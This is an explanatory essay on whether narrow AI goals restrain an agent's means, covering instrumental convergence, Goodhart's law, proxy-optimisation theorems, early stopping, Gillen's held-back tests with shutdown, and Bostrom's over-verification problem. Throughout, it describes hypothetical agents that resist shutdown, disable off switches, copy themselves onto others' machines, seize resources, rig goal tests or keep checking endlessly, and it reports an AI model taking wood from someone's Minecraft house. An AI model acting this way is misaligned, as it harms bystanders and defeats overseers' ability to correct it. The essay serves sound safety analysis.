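# Narrow Goals and Broad Means: Does Limiting an AI's Objective Limit What It Does to Achieve It?

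## What is a narrow goal, and why might buying one apple call for large means?

A *narrow goal* is a goal whose success condition concerns a small part of the world, a fixed amount or a short time. Buying one apple is a narrow goal, and ending world hunger is a broad one. Narrow goals appeal to people in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, because it seems that a powerful system with one small goal should do only small things to achieve it. Omohundro (2008) argued against this using the example of a chess-playing robot, and several writers have since extended the argument to almost every kind of goal. They argue that a capable agent with a modest goal may still have reason to gather money, take over computers or stop people from switching it off. Critics reply that the argument leaves out most of what restrains a real agent. The dispute also matters for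 large tasks, because some researchers, including Ngo and Yudkowsky, have discussed using a powerful AI for one *pivotal act*, a single act large enough to stop others from building an AI that destroys the world.

The argument is about *consequentialist agents*, which choose an action because they predict it will lead to an outcome they prefer. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, describes this kind of reasoning. The term comes from moral philosophy but has no ethical meaning here, so a burglar planning a break-in is a consequentialist agent too. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), the transcript of an exchange between two alignment researchers, Rohin Shah summarises such planning as forecasting what might happen, weighing the expected consequences, considering obstacles and searching for routes around them. Saying that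 the agent "wants" an outcome means that its choices favour whatever it predicts will bring that outcome about.

A *terminal goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an *instrumental goal* is something it wants only because it helps with another goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the two to driving. Drivers have different destinations, but nearly all of them have to stop for fuel, which they want only because it helps them get where they're going.

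### Four ways for a goal to be narrow

Suppose an agent's only terminal goal is to own one apple. It has no other wishes, kind or unkind. Its goal is narrow, but "narrow" can refer to several properties, and a goal can have some of them without the others.

A goal can be narrow in amount, as when one apple is enough and a second adds nothing. It can be narrow in time, if the agent must have the apple at noon and nothing after noon counts, or in place, if only an apple in this kitchen will do. It can also be narrow in subject matter, if success depends only on who owns an apple and not on the condition of the roads, the shop or the shopkeeper.

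Many goals are narrow in some of these ways and unlimited in others. The goal of Omohundro's robot is to play good chess, which is about as narrow in subject matter as a goal can be, but it has no limit on the number of games and no end date. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* considers a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, whose goal is to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. The entry says that such a system would build fortresses around the button and store energy to maintain and repair it. Much of what is alarming in this example comes from the phrase "as long as possible" rather than from the goal's narrowness.

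The apple is a cleaner case because the amount is fixed too. Even so, nothing in the goal concerns means. One can write the goal as a function $S$ that takes a way the world might turn out and returns 1 if the agent owns an apple in it and 0 if not. A consequentialist agent that cares about nothing else picks, from the set $\Pi$ of plans open to it, the plan with the highest chance of success:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} P(S = 1 \mid \pi)$$

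Narrowing the goal in amount, time, place or subject matter changes $S$ but not $\Pi$. Arbital treats terminal values and instrumental strategies as different types of thing, since terminal values belong to the function that scores outcomes and instrumental strategies are features of plans. A deadline makes slow plans useless, such as planting an orchard to have an apple by noon, but only because they would finish too late. A fast plan that upsets half the city could still be chosen.

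*Instrumental reach* is how much of the world an agent's means affect, as distinct from how much of it the agent's goal is about. $S$ does not limit this reach. The apple goal is about one fact, but a plan for achieving it could affect only a shop counter or extend to a power grid.

### Working back from the apple

Planners of this kind often work backward from the goal. In the last step, the agent pays for the apple and receives it. To do that, it needs money, a shop with an apple in stock, and transport between the shop and the kitchen. It must also keep running, because it can't place an order if someone has switched it off. Each of these becomes an instrumental goal with requirements of its own.

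Buying an apple requires money, transport and supply. The money must be in an account, and the payment must go through. A second account protects against a declined card, and a larger balance protects against many other problems, because cash can pay for a taxi when the bus fails. Transport requires a vehicle or a courier, fuel and an open road. Supply requires a stocked shelf, which depends on a wholesaler, a harvest and the weather. To make its supply more certain, an agent can reserve an apple, order from several shops or even get control of a source. Control would help because a grocer can change his mind, and according to the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a planner of this type prefers, all else equal, plans in which other agents make few relevant decisions.

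Unlike the other requirements, the agent's continued operation is necessary for every other step. Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that an agent whose goal is to play good chess should try to avoid being turned off, because it can't play while off. The same reasoning applies to an agent buying an apple, at least until the apple arrives. Yudkowsky, talking to Shah, recalls a similar example from Soares, in which a plan for getting a laser beam across a room without fog scattering it is naturally also a plan for preventing people from filling the room with fog. The apple agent likewise treats a person about to switch it off as an obstacle and looks for a way around them, as it would with a closed road.

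None of this requires a survival instinct. Arbital mocks the idea that it does by comparing the agent to air passengers. Passengers buy tickets because they want to go somewhere, but someone who noticed that everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket might conclude that passengers have a special drive to buy tickets, and would buy one from any stranger who offered. The apple agent's interest in staying switched on would likewise be only a means to its goal, and would vanish in any situation where staying on did not help it get the apple.

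Suppose, using invented numbers, that payment goes through with probability 0.995, transport works with probability 0.99, the shop has an apple with probability 0.99, and the agent keeps running long enough with probability 0.995. If these events are independent, the chance of getting an apple is the product of their probabilities, about 0.97.

The agent can improve on that by ordering from three shops, with separate accounts and couriers. A single order fails for reasons of money, transport or stock about 2.5% of the time, and all three fail together only about 15 times in a million. But the overall chance of success still can't exceed 0.995, because the agent has to keep running to see any of the orders through. Adding a hundred more shops would not raise that limit. To raise it, the agent has to reduce the chance of being shut down.

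### Three plans for one apple

Suppose the agent has three plans. The *single order* is an ordinary purchase, which counts as no disturbance to the world. The *triple order* takes two surplus apples that other people might have eaten, each counting as one unit of disturbance. The spare apples don't prevent the agent from succeeding, because even if the goal were exactly one apple, it could give two away. The *fortified order* adds copies of the agent on other people's machines, a private power supply and a disabled off switch, and counts as 1,000 units. All these figures are invented.

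| Plan | Chance of owning an apple | Disturbance to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Single order | 0.97 | 0 units |
| Triple order | 0.995 | 2 units |
| Fortified order | 0.9999 | 1,000 units |

An agent that counts only success chooses the fortified order because its chance of success is 0.9999 rather than 0.995, and it would do the same if the gap were a thousand times smaller. It isn't hostile, doesn't want power, and hasn't misunderstood its instructions.

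Now give the agent a second concern. Let each unit of disturbance cost it $w$, measured on the same scale as the chance of getting the apple, so that it scores a plan by its probability of success minus $w$ times the disturbance. Moving from the triple order to the fortified order gains 0.0049 in probability and adds 998 units. The move pays only if

$$w < \frac{0.9999 - 0.995}{1000 - 2} = \frac{0.0049}{998} \approx 0.000005$$

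Above that price, the agent switches to the triple order. Above 0.0125 (a gain of 0.025 divided by 2 extra units), it places the single order, as an ordinary buyer would.

The figure of 0.000005 is one part in 200,000. One unit is a stranger's lost apple, so an agent that cares about the stranger's apple just 1/200,000 as much as its own already leaves the off switch alone. The alarming conclusion therefore holds only for an agent that gives side effects almost no weight.

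Different made-up numbers would move the threshold in a fairly predictable direction. The triple order already has a 0.995 probability of success, so no rival plan can add more than 0.005. If a rival disturbs the world by a million units, a weight of 0.000000005 on disturbance is enough to reject it. The more destructive a plan is, the smaller the weight needed to reject it, provided that the agent's measure of disturbance registers the damage and the weight isn't exactly zero, in which case the damage has no effect on the choice.

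The threshold also depends on which other plans are available. Arbital warns against inferring that an agent will use some means merely because the means would help. Paying one seller 20,000 dollars for a ticket to San Francisco would get a traveller there, but another seller charges 400. A plan has to beat the best alternative. The apple agent could pay three shops in advance and ask them to deliver whether or not they hear from it again. It would then need to survive only for the minute it spends placing the orders. If this prepaid order succeeds with probability 0.9998 and disturbs the world by 3 units, the fortified order adds just 0.0001, and a weight of about one in ten million rules it out. When there are cheap and reliable ways to get something, as there are with apples, an agent has little to gain from drastic ones, though an agent with a weight of zero would still choose them for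 that small gain.

### What keeps a human buyer modest

People do not build defenses to make sure they can buy fruit, but not all of the reasons for this apply to a machine.

A human buyer uses modest means partly because effort is tiring and the stakes are low, and neither reason is moral. For a person who would pay a dollar for the apple, moving from the triple order to the fortified one is worth 0.0049 dollars, or about half a cent, which is not worth getting up from a chair for. Even the triple order is a bad bargain, since it adds two and a half cents' worth of assurance for the price of two more apples. The apple-only agent gives effort no weight unless the effort lowers its chance of success.

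People also have other aims, and someone who spends the afternoon and the money on securing an apple has neither left for them. Thorstad (2026) writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. These terminal goals compete with the one that money would serve. In the table's terms, they make up a positive $w$, which is large for most people.

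The law restrains many people because they respect it for its own sake, which is another of the competing values, and the rest because they fear the penalty. Other people also restrain a buyer. The buyer may care about the shopkeeper, and a shopkeeper who sees someone seizing the stockroom will call the police.

The apple-only agent neither respects the law nor cares about the shopkeeper, but it still has to reckon with the police. If they would probably foil the fortified order, its chance of success is far below 0.9999. A weak agent might estimate that chance at 0.4 and order from three shops instead. This would look like good citizenship from outside, but it would last only as long as the police could stop the agent. Good behaviour in a weak agent is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger one with the same goal would behave. It is better evidence if the agent has other aims, because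 those aims do not depend on whether anyone can stop it.

### Instrumental convergence

The money, transport and continued operation needed to buy an apple would also help with a great many other errands. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that a few instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, help with a wide range of terminal goals.

Omohundro argued in 2008 that, unless its designers take special precautions, a chess robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains some of the reasoning. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it develops subgoals of getting both. Having copies in several locations makes losing any one of them less serious. The philosopher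 Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the general claim in 2012, which Thorstad quotes. Bostrom wrote that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent's goal more likely to be realised, for a wide range of final goals and situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those values.

Arbital tries to define "a wide range" of goals by taking all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple language, treating each as a scoring function over outcomes, and discarding those too unwieldy to compute or plan with. A class of plans, such as those that acquire resources, is instrumentally convergent if it seems to contain the best plans for at least 90% of the remaining functions. The entry acknowledges that 90% is arbitrary, and nobody carries out the count, so the test relies on what seems likely given our beliefs about the world. The definition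 also allows exceptions. Someone whose goal is to preserve a particular oak does not cut it down for timber, even if other goals would favor doing so. A chess program that usually protects its pawns will sacrifice one when that leads to checkmate. Instrumental convergence therefore cannot by itself settle what the apple agent does, which also depends on the specific goal of buying one apple.

Of the two usual reasons for gathering resources, only one applies to buying a single apple. The reason that doesn't apply is that some goals are open-ended, so more resources mean more of the thing wanted. Arbital describes a superintelligence that wants as many paperclips as possible and could make $10^{55}$ of them by absorbing all the matter within reach. Peaceful trade would yield nowhere near that many, and so large a gain can outweigh a considerable dislike of side effects. An agent that wants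 one apple has no use for $10^{55}$ of them, but it still has the other reason, which is certainty. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists this reason separately, saying that whatever an AI's goals, it prefers plans that are more likely to succeed, and prefers fast plans to slow ones because they leave less time for something to go wrong. In the three-plan table, this reason was worth 0.0049. Narrow goals do give an AI a reason to use large means, but it is far weaker than the reason open-ended goals give, and writers who move from paperclips to apples without comment make the case for apples look stronger than it is.

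Thorstad disputes the inference in Bostrom's sentence from the claim that power would help realise many goals to the claim that many agents will pursue power. The inference is safe for an agent with a single goal, but not for one with several, which may decline to sacrifice its other goals. He adds that an argument for catastrophe must also show that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Most people want to be paid, but few rob banks and fewer still try to rule the world, partly because most find the prospect unappealing. The apple calculation gives him some support, since a very small competing concern was enough to reverse the choice, but it does not show whether the AI systems that people actually build will have such a concern.

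Another objection is that the agent may never consider the large plans. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University site, argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers gave it. However much computing power it has, the program cannot pursue strategies outside that space, so it never starts on the tactics Omohundro describes. This seems right for an ordinary chess engine, because its $\Pi$ contains chess moves and disabling the off switch is not one. But the post also raises the case of algorithms with an extended search space, and an agent that buys apples needs such a space, because its plans must cover shops, payments and couriers. Even then, its plans need not extend to its own hardware. Arbital similarly concedes that an agent does not see more computing power as useful unless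 it understands that it is a program and that it does better with more resources. The entry placed that understanding well beyond the machine learning of 2016.

An agent would use large means to buy an apple only if it could think of the fortified order, could carry it out, and gave almost no weight to what it disturbed. The first two conditions tend to become more likely as developers build more capable systems, while the third depends on what the agent wants. Shah agrees with Yudkowsky that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning, but he holds that such reasoning is frightening only to the extent that its aim is bad, and he thinks there is a fair chance of getting a good enough aim without great effort.

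The goal "own one apple" does not include that aim. Taken literally, as an agent's only goal, it gives no weight to anything else, which is almost certainly not what the person who wrote it meant. It is a *proxy*, a stated target that stands in for what its author wants. Under *Goodhart's law*, a proxy tends to stop tracking what it stood for once an agent optimises it strongly.

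## Why is a single stated outcome a poor proxy for what we want?

"Own one apple" is a poor proxy for what we want, even though it is clear and easy to check. The person who gives this instruction also wants the shop, the street and the bank account left in good order, but doesn't say so because a human shopper wouldn't need to be told. An instruction that also specified the apple's variety, weight and delivery time would still omit these other wishes.

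Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone puts pressure on them for purposes of control. This observation is the basis of Goodhart's law. Human shoppers who come home with an apple have usually hurt nobody to get it. An agent that selects plans only for apple ownership puts pressure on that regularity, so it may no longer hold.

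### Four ways for the link to break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimising a proxy can break the proxy's link with the goal. Some matter more than others for an agent searching through plans.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when a proxy equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. In a plan search, the error comes from the agent's own estimates. The plan with the highest estimated chance of getting the apple probably has a slightly lower real chance, because overestimated plans are more likely to rank first. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable, but it is mild, because higher scores still go with better results on average, and it gives an agent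 no reason to disable an off switch. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest form to beat, since Bayesian reasoning can correct for it.

*Extremal* Goodhart is a bigger problem for plan searches. A proxy that works over the range where people observed it may fail outside that range. For instance, wind speed varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. People have seen many apple purchases, all by buyers with ordinary powers, and in those cases owning an apple was a good sign that things went well. The fortified order in the three-plan table is far outside that range. The more plans an agent can consider, the more likely it is to find one that no shopper has tried. Because a proxy can stop working abruptly, a good record on small plans is weak evidence about large ones.

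*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone's action changes how the proxy relates to the goal. A teacher who alters grades raises the measure of learning without students learning any more. The apple agent can't cheat this crudely, because editing a receipt would not produce an apple, but a subtler version applies. An apple in the kitchen and a contented shopkeeper normally have a common cause, a sale. If the agent gets the apple without a sale, we lose that reason to expect a contented shopkeeper.

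*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with different aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. A search through plans has no such opponent, but an agent becomes one when it knows that a person judges it by a proxy, because it can then gain by shaping what the person sees. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimised AI models against a learned proxy for a better measure of quality. They did not expect their results to capture adversarial effects, because the models were too weak for such strategies, and they warned that their findings might not hold for stronger models.

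### When more of the proxy makes things worse

Suppose we divide 100 units of some resource, with $x$ going to securing the apple and $y$ to everything else the buyer cares about, so $x + y = 100$. The true value of a division is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, so both matter, with diminishing returns. The agent's proxy counts only $x$.

| $x$ (the proxy) | $y$ (omitted) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
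| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Starting from $x = 20$, the proxy is a good guide for 30 units, but true value then falls, and by $x = 80$ it is back to its starting level for the buyer. The proxy rises by exactly one with each unit, so it does not show that true value has begun to fall. The first unit adds about 0.05 to true value, while the last, from 99 to 100, subtracts 0.95. Someone who had tested the agent only up to $x = 50$ would have concluded that $x$ was an excellent proxy.

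Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world but gives a robot a goal that includes only $J$ of them, where $J < L$. The person's utility rises with every attribute, and the robot's proxy rises with every attribute it includes. A cost function also rises with every attribute, and only states within a fixed cost limit are possible, so the robot can't keep increasing every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. Under these assumptions, if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there.

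To prove this, suppose the robot has settled on a state in which an omitted attribute is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly doesn't lower the proxy score, and it frees resources that the robot can use to raise an attribute the proxy counts. The new state scores higher, so the old one was not the best available. The robot can repeat this until every omitted attribute is at its floor, which in the example means $y = 0$.

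How much the person loses depends on the floors. In the example, the floor keeps true value from falling below 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which optimisation eventually pushes utility below any level, however low. At least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. For any chosen level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good must also form a *compact* set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content and affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of the four the designers put in the proxy, optimising it eventually left the total worse than at the start.

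The proof depends on the agent being able to trade $y$ for $x$. If lowering $y$ frees nothing that can raise $x$, the agent has no reason to lower it. If the two attributes have separate budgets, with $y$ fixed at 80 and $x$ free to rise to 100, true value keeps rising, from 13.4 to 18.9. The agent cares no more about $y$ than before and might still damage it by accident, but it gains nothing by lowering it. Some omitted attributes even help the proxy, as good roads help a courier, and an agent would then have a reason to maintain them. The model excludes such cases by assuming that every attribute uses up some of the common budget.

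So whether the theorem applies to the apple depends on what the agent can use to make getting one more certain. Money, electricity and the shop's stock all qualify. So does people's ability to switch the agent off, as the fortified order showed. A mountain lake in another country probably doesn't, at least for a weak agent. A more capable agent can use more kinds of things, so the assumption of shared resources is doubtful for an ordinary shopping program but becomes more realistic as capability grows.

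In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the result about floors but criticises the compactness condition. He imagines a world whose value is the sum of its happiness and its beauty, with a proxy that counts only happiness. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, maximising the proxy removes all the beauty, yet the total rises from 4 to about 4.25 because beauty hits its floor before much harm is done. The compactness condition holds in this world even though total value rises. The condition also fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can still do harm in such a world.

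Neth replaces compactness with a condition he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted feature is above its floor today and every possible world with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. If so, maximising the proxy must end in a worse state than doing nothing. The square-root example satisfies the condition, since the start is worth 13.4 and no division with $y = 0$ is worth more than 10. Actual Balance is also easier to believe about the real world than compactness. It requires only that people forgot to mention something so important that no amount of what they did mention could make up for losing all of it.

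He concludes that maximising any fixed proxy is eventually self-defeating, though he does not object to using proxies in moderation. The best reply, which he raises himself, is that the results concern only the long run. They do not show how soon the proxy starts to do harm, so it may improve matters for as long as anyone uses it. This offers little reassurance about an agent that picks the single best plan out of all possible plans, because such an agent goes straight to the end point. But it matters a great deal for agents that search less thoroughly, as all existing ones do.

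### Why not name the missing variables?

One could reply that all this only shows that the goal was stated carelessly. If an employer pays salespeople by the number of cars sold, they will sell at a loss, and the employer should pay for profit too. Likewise, if the buyer cares about $y$, they should put $y$ in the goal.

Adding the missing variable to the goal can work well even when the weights are badly wrong. Suppose the buyer adds $y$ but tells the agent to maximise $2\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, which counts $x$ double. The agent chooses $x = 80$ and $y = 20$, for a true value of 13.4, only 0.7 below the best possible 14.1. The shape of the goal matters more than the weights. If the buyer instead writes the goal as a plain sum, $x + y$, every division scores 100 and the agent has no reason to prefer an even one. If the goal counts $x$ just one per cent more heavily than $y$, the agent moves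 everything to $x$, and true value falls to 10. So the buyer has to name the missing variable and also convey that running out of it is much worse than having a little less.

The harder problem is variables that nobody thought of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result holds for any incomplete list, so an agent whose goal mentions 99 attributes out of 100 will still drive the hundredth to its minimum if it can convert it into any of the others. Adding a variable to the goal protects only that variable. A longer list still helps, since losing one thing is usually better than losing ten, but the improvement may be small if the missing variable is something like people's ability to correct the agent.

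A commenter on *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, a 2025 post by the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen, gives an example from the computer game Minecraft. A user asked Claude Sonnet, an AI model, to collect wood, and it took the wood from someone's house. The commenter thinks that adding "without breaking my house" to the request would have prevented this. It might have, but such a condition is much easier to think of after the damage is done. The case is also weak evidence of Goodharting, since Gillen suspects that the model couldn't observe its surroundings well enough.

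Measurement is another obstacle. The designers of a recommendation system can count advertising revenue directly, but community well-being is very hard to measure, and a survey or a count of complaints would itself be a proxy. Even if the designers added well-being to the system's objective, the system would still be optimizing a proxy for it.

Lawyers and economists know this difficulty from contracts, which almost never cover every situation. People make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and anticipating every contingency and writing it down takes more effort than it is worth. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, conclude that gaps in an AI's goal are fundamental, and not just the result of poor engineering. Human contracts work despite their gaps because the people who carry them out know what their community regards as wrong and count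 that against an action, so a shopping contract needs no clause against robbery. On this view, the remedy is to build AI systems that fill the gaps as people do, rather than to write longer lists. This partly supports the reply, since an agent that had learned those norms would need very few of the missing variables spelled out.

### Could someone stop the optimisation in time?

If we can't add everything the goal leaves out, we might still be able to stop the agent before it reaches the bad part of the curve. In the square-root example, a buyer who stops the agent anywhere between $x = 20$ and $x = 80$ ends up better off.

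Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue for a limit of this kind on the training of general-purpose AI. A trained model never exactly satisfies the objective its developers wrote, because the model has finite capacity, the data are a finite sample and training stops short of the optimum. The objective also never captures everything the developers wanted, and strong enough optimisation can make this gap large enough to defeat their goal. Nobody can calculate in advance where this starts, because that would require writing down the true goal mathematically, which nobody can do. Maier, Maier and David therefore want developers to stop training early, with a safety margin, or to restrict the model's capacity.

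Maier and colleagues' argument draws on mathematical work that may not support such a general conclusion. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a proxy $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, where very large values are extremely rare, Goodhart's law is very weak. It becomes strong when large discrepancies are common enough, as with a power-law distribution whose tail is thicker than the goal's. Among the top-scoring options, a higher proxy score then goes with a *lower* true value. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. They call the strong case a plausible default because the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that the objective leaves free. The trade in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's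 proof lends this some support, since the agent there increases the discrepancy with every unit it moves, so the discrepancy isn't random noise. Still, calling the strong case a plausible default for AI systems is a judgement that has not been proved.

A more serious objection is that the argument undermines the limit it proposes. If nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can show that the limit falls short of it, or that a much looser limit would have been unsafe. The argument is a good reason for caution but doesn't establish how much is needed. Another problem is that the limit applies to training, whereas the apple problem arises when a trained agent chooses among plans. Less training would probably make the agent worse at planning, but this would protect the shopkeeper only indirectly.

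Early stopping also assumes that the proxy starts out roughly right. A commenter on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a post about one such stopping method, objects that the classic failures don't fit this assumption. Soviet factories with a target for the number of nails made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones, and once they did, the count no longer measured what the planners wanted at all.

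People could watch the results instead of fixing a limit in advance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can keep gaining from a robot by repeatedly changing its goal to the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. At $x = 20$, another unit of $x$ is worth twice as much as another unit of $y$, so $x$ is the right proxy. At $x = 50$, another unit of either is worth the same, and the person should stop. This method requires a robot that wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and does not interfere when they change its goal. Neth objects that working out which attributes matter most means measuring true value, and people use proxies because they can't do that. He prefers a looser rule he calls "chill optimization": optimize the proxy until things seem to be getting worse, then switch the system off and look for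 a better proxy. But harm may come late or have other causes, and the system has to let people switch it off.

An agent buying an apple is also hard to monitor because it compares plans before it acts. The whole shift from $x = 50$ to $x = 100$ can happen while it is choosing a plan, before there are any results to see. To catch the shift in time, a check has to examine the plan.

Gillen proposes a way to detect a faulty goal, modelled on how machine-learning researchers detect overfitting, where a model fits its training data but fails on new data. Researchers hold back some data and test the model on it. Gillen would similarly describe the desired outcome in many overlapping ways and hold back some of the descriptions as tests. For "bring me some coffee", the agent plans for hot coffee on the desk within five minutes. The held-back tests include normal use of energy and water, no loud noises,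 the same number of people in the house and about the usual spending. If a plan made without these tests passes them, it is probably an ordinary way of making coffee. If it fails, something is wrong with the goal. The tests needn't anticipate each harm. A check on electricity use might catch the fortified order even if the check's author had never thought of an AI copying itself.

A planner that knows about the tests will treat them as another obstacle. Gillen therefore builds the check into the agent's goal, which becomes "if the goal is correctly specified, pursue it; otherwise shut down". To find out which applies, the agent works out what plan it would have made for the original goal alone and runs the held-back tests on that plan. The simulated planning must include no hint that a test will follow. The agent must also regard the correctness of its goal as a fact it can discover but not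 change, just as a patient wants a medical test to be accurate and not merely favourable. As a precaution, Gillen would have the agent value shutdown more than success, so that if it did rig the test, it would do so in favour of shutting down.

One commenter on the post sees no principled difference between a clever, unexpected solution and a Goodharted one, so that blocking Goodharted solutions also blocks clever ones. Gillen replies that a Goodharted plan exploits a gap between the stated goal and the real one, and that tests covering only what people actually want won't block clever solutions. His own coffee list includes a test that doesn't fit this description, because it requires the agent to use the kettle in the kitchen. People expect coffee to be made that way, but most of them don't care whether it is.

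Another commenter makes probably the strongest objection, which is that a useful agent must prefer some plans that pass the test to others. If its preferences are complete and consistent, it can't be indifferent between shutdown and every one of those plans. Wherever it has a preference, it has some reason to influence the test result. Gillen replies that the conditional goal makes an honest result valuable to the agent, because the result determines what it should do next. That holds only if the agent treats the correctness of its goal as beyond its influence, and he admits that building such a belief into an advanced AI could be very difficult. He also says that the scheme requires designers to understand the AI's workings at the level of the algorithm.

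## Does a fixed amount or a deadline give the agent a reason to stop?

Writing a stopping point into a goal is a simpler precaution than testing the goal. A designer can ask for a fixed amount, set a deadline, reward speed, or tell the agent to accept any plan that is good enough. An agent may go further than its designer would like in order to get more of what it is pursuing, improve its chance of getting any at all, or find and repair a failure after it seems to have succeeded. A limit can remove one of these reasons and leave the others.

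### One million paperclips

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines an AI that manages a paperclip factory and is asked to make at least one million paperclips instead of as many as possible. He argues that it would keep going after making a million. A sensible agent never assigns a probability of exactly zero to having failed, because its evidence about its paperclips is fallible. Some might be missing or defective, and extra ones would make up the shortfall. Its goal doesn't penalize a surplus, so it makes more.

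An agent asked for exactly one million paperclips has no reason to make extra ones, since even one too many would miss the target. But it can still count the paperclips repeatedly, inspect each one for defects, and build more computers to work out whether it has overlooked something, such as the possibility that it hallucinated the whole batch. Bostrom then widens the target to anything between 999,000 and 1,001,000. This removes much of the doubt about small miscounts, but a hallucinated batch would still miss the target. He concludes that in every version the agent may expect to do better by continuing than by stopping, which is the *over-verification problem*.

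Soares describes a smaller job, filling a cauldron, in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, slides adapted from a talk by Yudkowsky. An enchanted broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and it looks for the action with the highest expected score. In a version published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, the broom is already 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full. It can raise its expected score by at most 0.001, but it puts any spare resources towards that gain because it has no other use for them.

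### When is another check worth making?

Counting paperclips does not make any. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, describes an agent that wants ten paperclips and always finds it more valuable to become surer of them than to stop. As a general claim this is too strong. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it has succeeded. A recount might raise this to 99.9%, or it might reveal a missing paperclip and lower it to zero. If we weight each possible result $e$ by its probability, the agent's average confidence after the recount is still 99%:

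$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(S=1 \mid e) = P(S=1)$$

The recount therefore helps only if a bad result would lead the agent to repair the failure. If $p$ is the chance that the goal has failed, $d$ the chance that a check would detect the failure, $r$ the chance that the agent could then put it right, and $c$ the cost of checking, the value of a check is

$$V = p\,d\,r - c$$

When $r$ is zero, checking is worthless however large the doubt. Someone who has posted their entry to a competition gains nothing by proofreading their own copy after the competition has closed. Bostrom's agent is in a different position because it still has a factory, so if it counts 999,998 paperclips, it can make two more. (An agent whose goal was to *be certain* of having a million paperclips would value checking even without a chance of repair, but that is a different goal.)

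An agent that cannot repair a failure still has a reason to seek certainty, and so to take its precautions early. A competitor who cannot correct an entry after posting it will likewise proofread more carefully beforehand.

Even a small loss of utility from each check gives the agent a reason to stop. Suppose the chance of failure is 1%, a check detects 90% of failures, and the agent can repair any it finds. The first check is worth 0.009 of the goal's value. Each check that finds nothing reduces the remaining doubt about tenfold, so the next four are worth roughly 0.0009, 0.00009, 0.000009 and 0.0000009. If each check reduces the agent's utility by one millionth of the goal's value, the agent makes four checks and stops. If the loss is a thousand times smaller, it makes seven. Bostrom is right that the doubt never quite disappears, but the agent keeps checking forever only if there is no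 such loss.

In practice, repeated checks don't stay this effective, because they share the same faults. An agent with a corrupted memory can recount a hundred times without discovering the corruption. After a few recounts, most of the remaining doubt concerns errors that recounting can't catch, so the agent has more to gain from a new kind of check, such as building a second computer to examine the first. If the designers penalized a glance at the shelf and a computer the size of a city by the same small amount, the agent might find the computer worth building, so the penalty has to grow with the scale of the means.

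Bostrom allows for this remedy, since he exempts agents whose goals penalise wide-ranging effects on the world. He says it is much easier to believe one has solved the problem than to solve it, but he doesn't claim that it is unsolvable.

Even without a penalty, acting can make the agent less likely to meet its goal. Handling paperclips may bend them, and an agent that commandeers a power station to run its recounts may provoke people into destroying the factory. An agent that can't rule out having failed also can't rule out that further action will cause a failure, so it has something to lose by continuing production, contrary to what Bostrom writes. It has to compare two tiny probabilities, and may conclude that it should leave the paperclips alone or that it should move them to a guarded vault. Resistance from other people, such as the police in the apple case, restrains only a weak agent,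 so a penalty that designers build in is more dependable.

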